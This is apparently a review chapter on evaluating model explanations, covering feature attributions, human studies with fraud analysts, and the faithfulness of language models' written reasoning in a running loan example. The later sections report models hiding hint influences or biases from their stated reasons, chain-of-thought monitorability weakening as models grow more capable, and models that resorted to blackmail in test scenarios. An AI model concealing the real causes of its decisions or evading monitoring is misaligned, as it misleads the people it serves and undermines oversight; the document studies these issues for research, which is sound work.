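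Liao and colleagues note that a compact explanation reduces mental workload but isn't necessarily easy to understand. For example, the formula $s = 4hu + 3d + 2.5q$ is shorter than a refusal letter, but most applicants could not understand it.

### Measures computed without people

Counting the features in an explanation is the simplest proxy for comprehensibility. It assumes that every feature takes the same effort to understand and that the reader knows what the feature names mean.

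Entropy also takes account of how evenly an attribution is spread:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|}$$

Here $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total attribution. Lower entropy means that a few features dominate, which supposedly makes the explanation easier to take in. The applicant's Shapley values have an entropy of 1.37, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four features. Against the reference with high utilisation, her values are (4, 0, 3, 2.5) and the entropy is 1.08. But an explanation that falsely put all 9.5 points on her postcode would have an entropy of 0, the best possible score. Replacing the feature names with codes such as "v07" would make the explanation harder to understand without changing the entropy.

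One way to measure the comprehensibility of a rule is to count its conditions. With a cut-off of 6, one rule with four conditions exactly describes the lender's decisions. The lender refuses anyone with a short history and high utilisation who also has a delinquency or several recent inquiries. Counting conditions assumes that readers understand "and" and "or" equally well.

Evidence for these proxies is mixed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues (2018) with 100 participants, in which longer explanations, repeated variables and more new concepts made people slower and less satisfied. It also describes a study in which people given a lot of information did not perform significantly better or worse than people given little. The length of an explanation may therefore indicate how much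 effort it takes to use better than it indicates how well people will perform with it.

### Predicting the model's output

In a simulation test, people use explanations to predict what the model will do. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran two versions of this test with 32 trained undergraduates, who gave 2,166 usable responses. The students predicted whether a model would call a movie review positive in one task, and whether it would put a person's income above $50,000 in the other.

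In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then repeated the predictions after studying the same 16 examples with explanations. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers used equal numbers of cases where the model was right and wrong, so that participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer. They also kept the explained examples separate from the forward-test cases, because a LIME explanation can reveal the output it explains.

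The study tested five explanation methods. LIME improved participants' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71% without explanations, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Explanations that compared the input with a typical training example improved accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, from 63%, with a similar margin. None of the other 18 comparisons showed a significant change. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would look significant by chance even if no method worked, so the two positive results are weaker evidence than they seem.

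Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. The ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly. For the income data, an explanation combining four methods had an average rating of 5.1 but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. An evaluator who had collected only ratings would have overestimated how much this explanation helped.

The refused applicant's case shows that a low score on such a test can come from using an explanation for the wrong question. Suppose she has to say whether the lender would approve her after she fixed one problem. She subtracts each Shapley value from 9.5 and gets 7.5 for history, 7.5 for utilisation, 6.5 for delinquency and 7 for inquiries. All four are above 6, so she answers "refused" every time. But fixing history or utilisation would bring her down to 5.5, so half her answers are wrong, although the values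 are exact and her arithmetic is correct. Shapley values don't measure the effect of fixing a single problem. The rule with four conditions gives the right answer in all four cases.

Pinto and Paquette point out that simulation tests measure faithfulness and intelligibility together, since people need an accurate, understandable explanation to succeed. They also warn that people can pass without knowing what a model is for. In their own test of a model that detects students gaming a learning program, participants match patterns in a coloured grid whose rows have labels like "v07", which someone could do perfectly and still be unable to help a student.

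### Spotting the model's errors

People who can predict a model's output don't necessarily notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight, and they saw either its coefficients or only its output. All versions of the model made the same predictions in almost every case, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the model was presented.

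In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting their model's output, and those who saw all eight coefficients of the eight-feature model were worst. But people did not follow the two-feature model with visible coefficients any more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden ones, even though following it would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments.

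The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who couldn't, even though the coefficients were a perfectly faithful explanation, were the same for everyone and, in the two-feature version, were the easiest to use for prediction.

A second experiment with typical US prices gave the same result. The effect disappeared in the third, where participants priced every apartment themselves before they learned about the model. In the fourth, a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms also removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the coefficients overload people, who then fail to notice that the apartment is unusual. The warning's effect fits that explanation, but a warning would also help someone who had noticed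 the bathrooms and still found the formula convincing.

Experts have trouble too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine an income model using either SHAP or a readable additive model with built-in charts. The researchers had prepared six problems for them to find. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. Four of the 11 noticed this change. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

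Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it and no less likely to call the explanations reasonable. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score on a chart of a single prediction meant, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Participants who used the additive model read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP. Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

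### Deciding better: two experiments with fraud analysts

Few jobs require people to predict a model's output. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at this task, called simulation, did not predict how much explanations helped with a real task. A test of real decisions also needs a comparison group that sees the model's output without the explanation. The paper criticises an earlier trial with five anaesthetists for leaving out this group, since any benefit could have come from the model's warnings alone.

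Two experiments at the same online retailer included this comparison. The retailer's model scores purchases for fraud risk, and human analysts review the uncertain ones. In the first experiment, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts accepted or declined real past purchases. They first saw only the purchase data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation listing the six most important features. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Half the purchases were fraudulent.

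Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and the same explanation methods, but made several changes:

- They used the actual fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work.
- The main measure was lost revenue instead of accuracy.
- Each condition had 500 purchases, up from 200 without explanations and 300 with them.
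- Two new conditions used fake explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.
- Analysts answered the same questions about confidence and information quality in every condition, and gave interviews afterwards.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first study (%) | Accuracy, second study (%) | Revenue lost, second study (%) | Seconds per decision, first study | Seconds per decision, second study |
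|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0 | 76.6 | 9.5 | 59.5 | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0 | 82.2 | 8.9 | 44.6 | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7 | 81.9 | 9.7 | 45.7 | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 80.9 | 10.0 | 43.0 | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6 | 83.2 | 11.6 | 50.3 | 57.7 |
| With random features | – | 82.7 | 9.0 | – | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2 | 9.7 | – | 62.2 |

Jesus and colleagues concluded that analysts made the best decisions with the data alone, that the score made them faster but less accurate, and that explanations restored some of the lost accuracy. In the second study, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, and explanations brought no further improvement. Analysts were significantly slower with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone.

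Amarasinghe and colleagues made all the changes at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each one. They suggest that the fraud rate and the measure of success may have mattered most. Calculations from the published figures narrow down which changes mattered most.

The fraud rate explains why data alone was best. In the first study, analysts with only the data caught 36% of the frauds and wrongly declined 16% of the legitimate purchases. If those rates stayed the same in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would be 0.15 × 36 + 0.85 × 84, or about 77%. The same calculation gives 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations, so every explanation method would beat the data alone.

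But the fraud rate doesn't explain the rest, because even after this adjustment, the score lowers accuracy in the first study and explanations raise it again. The switch to lost revenue doesn't explain it either, because explanations didn't clearly improve accuracy in the second study. Amarasinghe and colleagues also suggest that analysts who expect little fraud do badly on a sample that is half fraud. This fits the first study, where analysts accepted about three quarters of the purchases or more. But it would lower accuracy in every condition, so it doesn't obviously explain the differences between them.

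Chance may explain much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the first study found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Neither study found a significant gain on that comparison. Their results differ on the effect of the score itself, which significantly lowered accuracy in one study and raised it in the other. Both studies used a lenient 10% threshold for significance, and the first had only 200 purchases in each of these two conditions.

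The new measure changes how the methods compare. It counts a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase price and a wrongly declined purchase as a loss of 0.8 times the price. LIME had the highest accuracy in the second study but also the highest loss. Compared with the score alone, LIME led analysts to decline fewer legitimate purchases (8% against 12%) but also to catch fewer frauds (39% against 49%). For 100 purchases of equal value, that means about 3.4 fewer wrong refusals, which saves 2.7 purchase prices, and 1.6 more missed frauds, which costs 4.8. The differences in lost revenue were not statistically significant, so this doesn't prove that LIME is harmful, but it does show that a method can score well on accuracy and badly on lost revenue.

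The option to pass a case on also affects the timings, because the second study adds ten minutes for each case passed on. The score reduced the share of such cases from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds it saved per decision.

Analysts were less confident with the fake explanations and rated the available information much worse, but they lost about as little revenue as with real ones. Real explanations raised confidence without improving results. Analysts were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME. The same three people had liked LIME least in the first study, where its explanations were repetitive, with one feature appearing in about 90% of them.

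The second study doesn't establish that explanations are useless for this job. The three analysts were the company's entire team, they saw the conditions in a fixed order, and they had little time to learn how to use each method. Analysts caught 30% to 41% of the frauds with an explanation, real or fake, and 49% with the score alone, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so a real drop could have gone undetected. In the interviews, the analysts asked for context that a list of six features and their contributions didn't give them, such as how the highlighted features compared with the company's past decisions.

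### Explanations rewritten as prose

Language models can turn attributions into sentences. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) distinguishes a description, which puts SHAP's output into words, from a narrative, which connects the main features into a story about the case. For the refused applicant, a description would say that short history added 2 points and high utilisation added 2. A narrative might say that she has drawn most of her credit while having little track record of repaying it. The narrative is easier to read and correctly conveys the interaction between the two factors, but the language model would have guessed that interaction, because the Shapley values don't contain it, and it could guess wrong in another case.

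*ContextualSHAP* (2025) adds generated text to SHAP charts. Laypeople said they understood the charts better with text, and better still when the text was tailored to their situation. Experts saw little difference between generic and tailored text. These results come from participants' own ratings, which Hase and Bansal found to be a poor guide to performance.

Martens and colleagues (2025) also tested understanding. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that general users found stories based on SHAP more convincing than SHAP's own output in 93% of cases. With the stories, users also tended to do much better on an objective test of how well they understood the model's reasoning. The stories did not affect how often users agreed with the model.

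In their own experiment, Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a threshold. Participants saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o wrote each explanation from the facts of the case rather than from SHAP values, and nothing guaranteed that the explanations were faithful.

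No style of explanation meaningfully changed accuracy, although the researchers had expected it to fall as persuasion increased. The explanations did make people follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive styles may also have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

Accuracy alone can hide this kind of over-reliance. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and an explanation makes people follow it 10 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. Their overall accuracy gains 7 points from the model's right predictions and loses 3 from its wrong ones, so it rises by 4 points even though people have not become better at spotting errors. An evaluator should therefore report how often people follow right and wrong outputs separately.

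Language models can also replace the human judges. Marusich and colleagues describe Explingo, a 2024 system by Zytek and colleagues, in which one language model writes narratives from SHAP values and another grades them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The narratives scored especially well on accuracy and completeness. These grades don't show whether a person who read the narratives would understand the model being explained.

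Agreement with human ratings would not be enough to validate a grader of this kind, because if those ratings don't predict how well people do, a grader that reproduced them perfectly wouldn't either. A better check is to give people a simulation test with several kinds of explanation and see whether the grader ranks the explanations in the order of people's test scores. A language model used as a stand-in participant can also easily add up eight coefficients, whereas the people who saw eight coefficients did worst in the apartment experiments. Its results would therefore probably not show when a long explanation overloads people.

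### Are simpler explanations better?

The apartment experiments support simplicity to some extent, since people predicted the two-feature model's output better than the eight-feature model's. But a short list leaves out true information. If the lender gave the applicant only her two largest Shapley values, for delinquency and inquiries, she would not learn that lower utilisation alone would get her the loan.

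Hase and Bansal give a similar example, in which one method explained a model's positive verdict on a movie review with a single word, "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the model's verdict after several words, including "bittersweet", had been changed. The explanation didn't help them because it applied only to reviews containing that word. Simplifying the model itself can also cause problems. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that additive models using only a few variables can miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups.

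A short explanation can be adequate. "Lower utilisation would have got you the loan" omits three of the four factors, but it is true and answers the applicant's question. A short explanation does harm when it omits something the reader needs for the task, or when she thinks it is complete. Evaluators can test for this by asking people about the omitted features. If most people who see the two-item list say that lower utilisation wouldn't help, the list is too short for that purpose, even if they found it easy to read.

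Explanations that are easy to understand can also lead people to accept wrong outputs. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021) with more than 1,500 participants. Those who saw an explanation for each recommendation were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, even incorrect ones.

Defenders of simplicity can reply that faithfulness does not improve an explanation nobody can use. Pinto and Paquette hold that a useful explanation must be at least minimally faithful and intelligible. This is right for the applicant, because a list of 800 exact contributions would help her no more than a refusal without reasons. But an expert can shorten a long, faithful explanation for her, while no one can recover the truth from a simple explanation that is false. This is a reason to keep the full record and write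 short versions from it for particular readers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that decision aids hide a model's details until the user asks for them, which is compatible with this approach.

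## The three criteria applied to language models

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. The model reads the refused applicant's file and writes "refuse", followed by a paragraph of reasons. This changes three things for an evaluator. The explanation now comes from the same system as the decision. The output can differ from run to run, because the model picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities. Single words also make poor features, because their effect depends on the words around them. Removing "never" from "She has never missed a payment" reverses the sentence's meaning, so an importance score for "never" alone tells the evaluator little.

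In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) avoid the last problem by giving the model a table of named fields and treating each field as a feature. They can then compute SHAP values, which takes about 440 runs of the model per loan. For free text, evaluators can instead test the reasons the model writes, or attribute the output to features inside the network.

### Planting a hint

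Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this reasoning word by word like any other text, so it may not be an accurate record of how the model reached the answer, and it needs testing as other explanations do.

The standard test of faithfulness is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

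Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

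These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's main classifier was a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second classifier, which searched for keywords first and used model judges only when it found none, put the overall rate at 82.6%.

| Hint | Acknowledged, model judge (%) | Acknowledged, keywords first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
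| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The gap is widest for the professor hint. Reasoning that contains "the professor thinks B, but let me work it out" passes a keyword search, even if the model then chooses B because of the professor. The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B comes first with keywords and seventh with the model judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in the 2025 study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

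Some of the apparent failures may be due to chance. If a model guesses at random among four options on a fifth of the questions, it will switch to the hinted answer by chance in about 4% of runs (0.2 × 3/4 × 1/4). In those runs, the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge. The models' average switching rates were 20% to 45%, so chance can't explain most of the cases, but it could lower the faithfulness rates somewhat. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released a filter meant to make tests of this kind less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

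An applicant would probably see only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counted keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. Only the reasoning mentioned the hint in 55.4% of these cases, and only the final answer did in 0.5%.

### Changing one fact in a loan application

Real loan files seldom contain hints like these. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) look for ordinary facts that change a model's decision without appearing among its stated reasons. One language model proposes facts that might matter. For each fact, it writes two versions of each application that differ only in that fact, and the tested model decides both. The method reports the fact if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model cites it in its reasoning in no more than 30%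 of the pairs where the decision flipped.

Researchers tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when one added sentence said they belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In two versions of one application, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio first as an insurmountable problem and then as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and two favoured formally written applications.

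The 12.4% figure may understate how often the model reports a real influence of religion, because some decisions may have flipped at random, leaving no influence to report. Calculating back from the published significance level suggests that about 350 decisions flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority-religion version and 130 against it. Religion may have counted against some applicants, but many of the 130 flips could be random variation, in which case a similar number of the 220 could be too. The 3.7-point shift holds even if many of the flips were random.

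The method can also overstate disclosure, because it counts a model's denial that a factor mattered as a citation of that factor. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related fact in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and in loan cases Grok sometimes called demographic details "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail did change the decision, that statement is false, but the filter would still treat the influence as disclosed.

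### Predicting the model from its own reasons

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests depend on models falling for hints, which stronger models do less often. They ask instead whether a model's reasons help someone predict its answers to slightly different questions. This is Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, with language models as the predictors instead of students. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasons deliver:

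$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with reasons}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If predictors are right 70% of the time without the reasons and 79% with them, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each altered question differed from the original in at most two fields. Both were real records where possible, which avoids the unrealistic inputs that are a problem in many removal tests. The NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models.

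But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved despite that principle.

An explanation that helps someone predict a model might still be merely plausible, since any sensible account of heart disease could help them predict a model that is sensible about heart disease. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing the model's reasons with those of an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own reasons did better in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other model's reasons gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the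 NSG doesn't depend on the model explaining itself.

A high NSG with such predictors doesn't show that an applicant would understand the reasons. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses human participants and model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

Evidence from lending is weaker, and US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI. AlMarri and colleagues asked four small models whether each field in three financial datasets would push a prediction up, down or neither way. The models' answers matched the direction of their SHAP values for 25% to 57% of the fields on average, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers suspect that the models were responding to field names, for example by treating "profit" as positive whatever its effect on the output. These models could barely predict the outcomes, so we can infer little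 about stronger ones from this result. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats such self-explanations as unverified claims to check against SHAP. That is a sensible precaution, though a mismatch doesn't show whether the self-explanation or the SHAP value is wrong.

### Will written reasoning stay informative?

Reasoning that omits some influences can still help an observer detect serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. *Monitorability* means how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. This requires less than faithfulness because the reasoning only has to contain signs of the behaviour being monitored.

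OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studies two properties relevant to monitoring a model's written reasoning. The first is how well the model can solve problems without writing anything down. The better it is at this, the less its written reasoning has to contain. This ability rises as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the network's design. The second is how much the model can control what its written reasoning looks like. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase this control.

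Wang and colleagues call both properties imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning. Tests like those above are still needed to measure how often a model leaves something out, because being able to do so doesn't show how often it happens. But a good score on these tests is weak evidence about models released a year later.

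### Attribution to features inside the network

An evaluator can also look inside the model instead of reading what it writes. Each layer of a language model represents the text as a list of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that converts this list into a much longer one, mostly zeros, and then converts it back. Each entry in the longer list is a feature that ideally stands for one idea, such as praise. An entry's size, called its activation, indicates how strongly the idea is present.

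In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP identifies the features that matter. They used film-review sentences, the language model GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the features whether a sentence is positive, and used SHAP to divide the probe's score among the features. The main comparison covered 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences.

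They then measured each feature's real effect by *steering*, which means adding a set amount to the feature's activation, converting the list back and letting the language model continue. The effect is the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Importance is the size of the change, and direction also includes its sign.

SHAP's ranking had a correlation of 0.256 with measured importance and −0.054 with direction. The probe's plain weights correlated better with direction (0.410) but worse with importance (0.096).

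SHAP loses the direction of a feature's effect here even though it uses the same weights. The probe is a logistic regression, so SHAP again multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from a reference, in this case its average activation in a background sample. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these values over many sentences from the same collection as the background, so the differences nearly cancel and chance can decide the sign. For example, if a feature has a weight of 2 and its average activation is 0.50 in the background and 0.48 in the test sentences, its average SHAP value is 2 × (0.48 − 0.50) = −0.04, although raising the feature raises the probe's score.

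The near-zero correlation is therefore stronger evidence against averaging signed SHAP values than against SHAP itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed also blame averaging. In a separate test that set active features to zero, the direction correlation was 0.144 for SHAP values computed sentence by sentence and −0.311 for averaged SHAP values.

A poor match is also likely because SHAP explains the probe, while steering changes GPT-2. The probe may rely on information in the layer that GPT-2 doesn't use to predict the next word, in which case even an exact explanation of the probe would misdescribe GPT-2. Comparing attribution methods with each other would not reveal this mismatch. For a second, nonlinear probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at most 0.28 with measured importance.

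The methods also handled missing information poorly. When the researchers added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Lenders would have reason to worry about this, because they often refuse applicants for what their files lack. All these results come from one layer of one small model on one task. In repeated tests on random sets of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

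### Stability when the output is sampled

Rerunning a language model can change the decision as well as the reasons, whereas rerunning an explanation method on the lender's formula could change only the reasons. Developers can lower the randomness setting, or *temperature*, to zero so that the model always picks the most likely word. But *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that this guarantees identical output only if the software is deterministic, which depends on the hardware, the numerical libraries and how the system groups requests. A repeatable answer may also still be arbitrary, as when it comes from a fixed random seed.

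A useful definition of stability should separate the decision from the reasons. Suppose the lender runs the model ten times on the applicant's file. It refuses her seven times, giving delinquency as the main reason four times and utilisation three times. The decision is 70% stable. Among the refusals, 9 of the 21 pairs of runs agree on the main reason, or 43%. Comparing the reasons across all ten runs would mix these two figures, because an approval should come with different reasons from a refusal. To test a slightly altered file, the lender should run both versions many times and check whether the reasons differ more between the versions than between two batches of runs on the same file.

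Even a perfect predictor can't foresee random answers, so Mayne and colleagues calculated the highest NSG possible given how unstable each model's answers were. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for gemma-3-27B-it, which scored 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

Resampling can also show when a model settles on its answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) keeps the first part of a chain of thought, generates the rest $N$ times, and defines stability as the share of continuations that reach the original answer:

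$$\text{stability}(c_{<t})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[y^{(n)}=y\bigr]$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the reasoning kept so far, $y$ is the original answer and $y^{(n)}$ is the answer in continuation $n$. Suppose 14 of 20 continuations end in refusing the applicant when no reasoning is kept, 19 when a sentence about her delinquency is kept, and 19 when a sentence about her inquiries is kept as well. The values are 0.70, 0.95 and 0.95, so the second sentence made no visible difference. High stability doesn't mean the answer is right, since models can settle on a wrong answer very early.

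Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single chain of thought is not enough to establish what caused an answer. They resampled the reasoning of models that had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, and found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether they did so. But this test measures the effect of the sentence, not necessarily the effect of the fact it mentions. The lender's model can read the inquiries directly from the file, so they may affect the decision even if the sentence about them doesn't.

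An applicant who asks why the lender's system refused her would learn more from the pattern over many runs than from the reasons given in a single run, even if those reasons are true of that run. She would learn, for example, that the system would have approved her three times in ten.

### Fluent reasons and the plausibility gap

A feature attribution can look wrong, and if SHAP gave the applicant's postcode 4 points, someone at the lender would probably notice. A language model, however, has learned from many human explanations what a good reason for refusing a loan sounds like, and it can write "a recent delinquency" whether or not the delinquency affected its output. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds that when an ordinary model reasons aloud because a user asks it to, that text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as its other output. Training can therefore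 make reasons more convincing without making them more accurate, so readers are less likely to notice a wrong reason than they would be in a cruder explanation. The persuasive explanations from GPT-4o, for example, led people to follow right and wrong predictions alike.

A model can give misleading explanations without hiding anything. Mayne and colleagues found that in their income task, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. They think models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use the most relevant facts. Arcuschin and colleagues note that the cause matters less for oversight, because the stated reasons omit the influence either way. In their loan example, even a more careful reader would miss the problem without comparing the two applications, because each account of the debt ratio is reasonable on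 its own.

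## What trustworthy-AI ethics guidelines ask of explanations

Researchers can choose their own criteria for explanations, but companies that sell or use AI systems also have to satisfy public bodies. Since 2019, several have published guidelines for trustworthy AI, which researchers cite as a reason to measure particular properties of explanations. Most of the guidelines call for understandable explanations. Few state outright that explanations must be true of the model, and none requires them to be stable.

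### The EU guidelines and their checklist

An independent High-Level Expert Group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Under *explicability*, one of the group's four ethical principles, decisions should be explainable "to the extent possible" to the people they affect, because nobody can properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Under transparency, the group adds that an explanation of a system's decision-making process should be timely and suit the expertise of its reader, who may be a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. Comprehensibility is therefore an explicit aim, but faithfulness is only implied, since an account that doesn't match the decision-making process hardly explains it.

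A year later, the High-Level Expert Group on AI turned its guidelines into questions for developers in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Only two questions are about explainability: whether the developer explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it continuously surveys users to find out if they understand those decisions. An earlier version also included a question about whether the developer had tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible, which is close to Rudin's position. The final version, which followed a trial with companies, omits that question.

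A lender could invent clear reasons for its refusals and still truthfully report that its users understand them. The question closest to a faithfulness check is whether the developer can trace which model or rules led to a decision. A log showing that version 3 of the model scored the applicant's file would answer that, but it wouldn't show which of her four problems contributed to the refusal. The group also accepts that some black boxes can't be explained, and suggests traceability, auditability and open communication about the system's capabilities as alternatives.

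Both questions refer to "users", although the group elsewhere calls the people affected by a system "subjects". In lending, the user may be a loan officer and the refused applicant a subject. A lender could therefore answer yes to both questions after briefing only its own staff, even though the group's introduction to the questions says that those affected must understand the decision. Hase and Bansal's experiment suggests that a survey that only asks people whether they think they understand is weak evidence that they do.

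The group calls explainability crucial for users' trust, but it also asks developers whether they have procedures to stop users from relying on the system too much. These aims can conflict. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people followed both right and wrong predictions from GPT-4o more often when it explained them. The group does ask developers to identify and document conflicts between its requirements.

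### The OECD and NIST principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Under Principle 1.3, *Transparency and explainability*, developers and users of AI should, "where feasible and useful", provide "plain and easy-to-understand information" on the data, factors, processes and/or logic that led to an output, so that those affected can understand it.

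The words "led to" imply faithfulness, because a factor the model ignored did not lead to the decision. But "and/or" lets a lender choose what to disclose. The lender could disclose only the source of the data, for example by saying "We based this decision on your credit bureau file." That statement is plain and true, but the applicant learns almost nothing from it.

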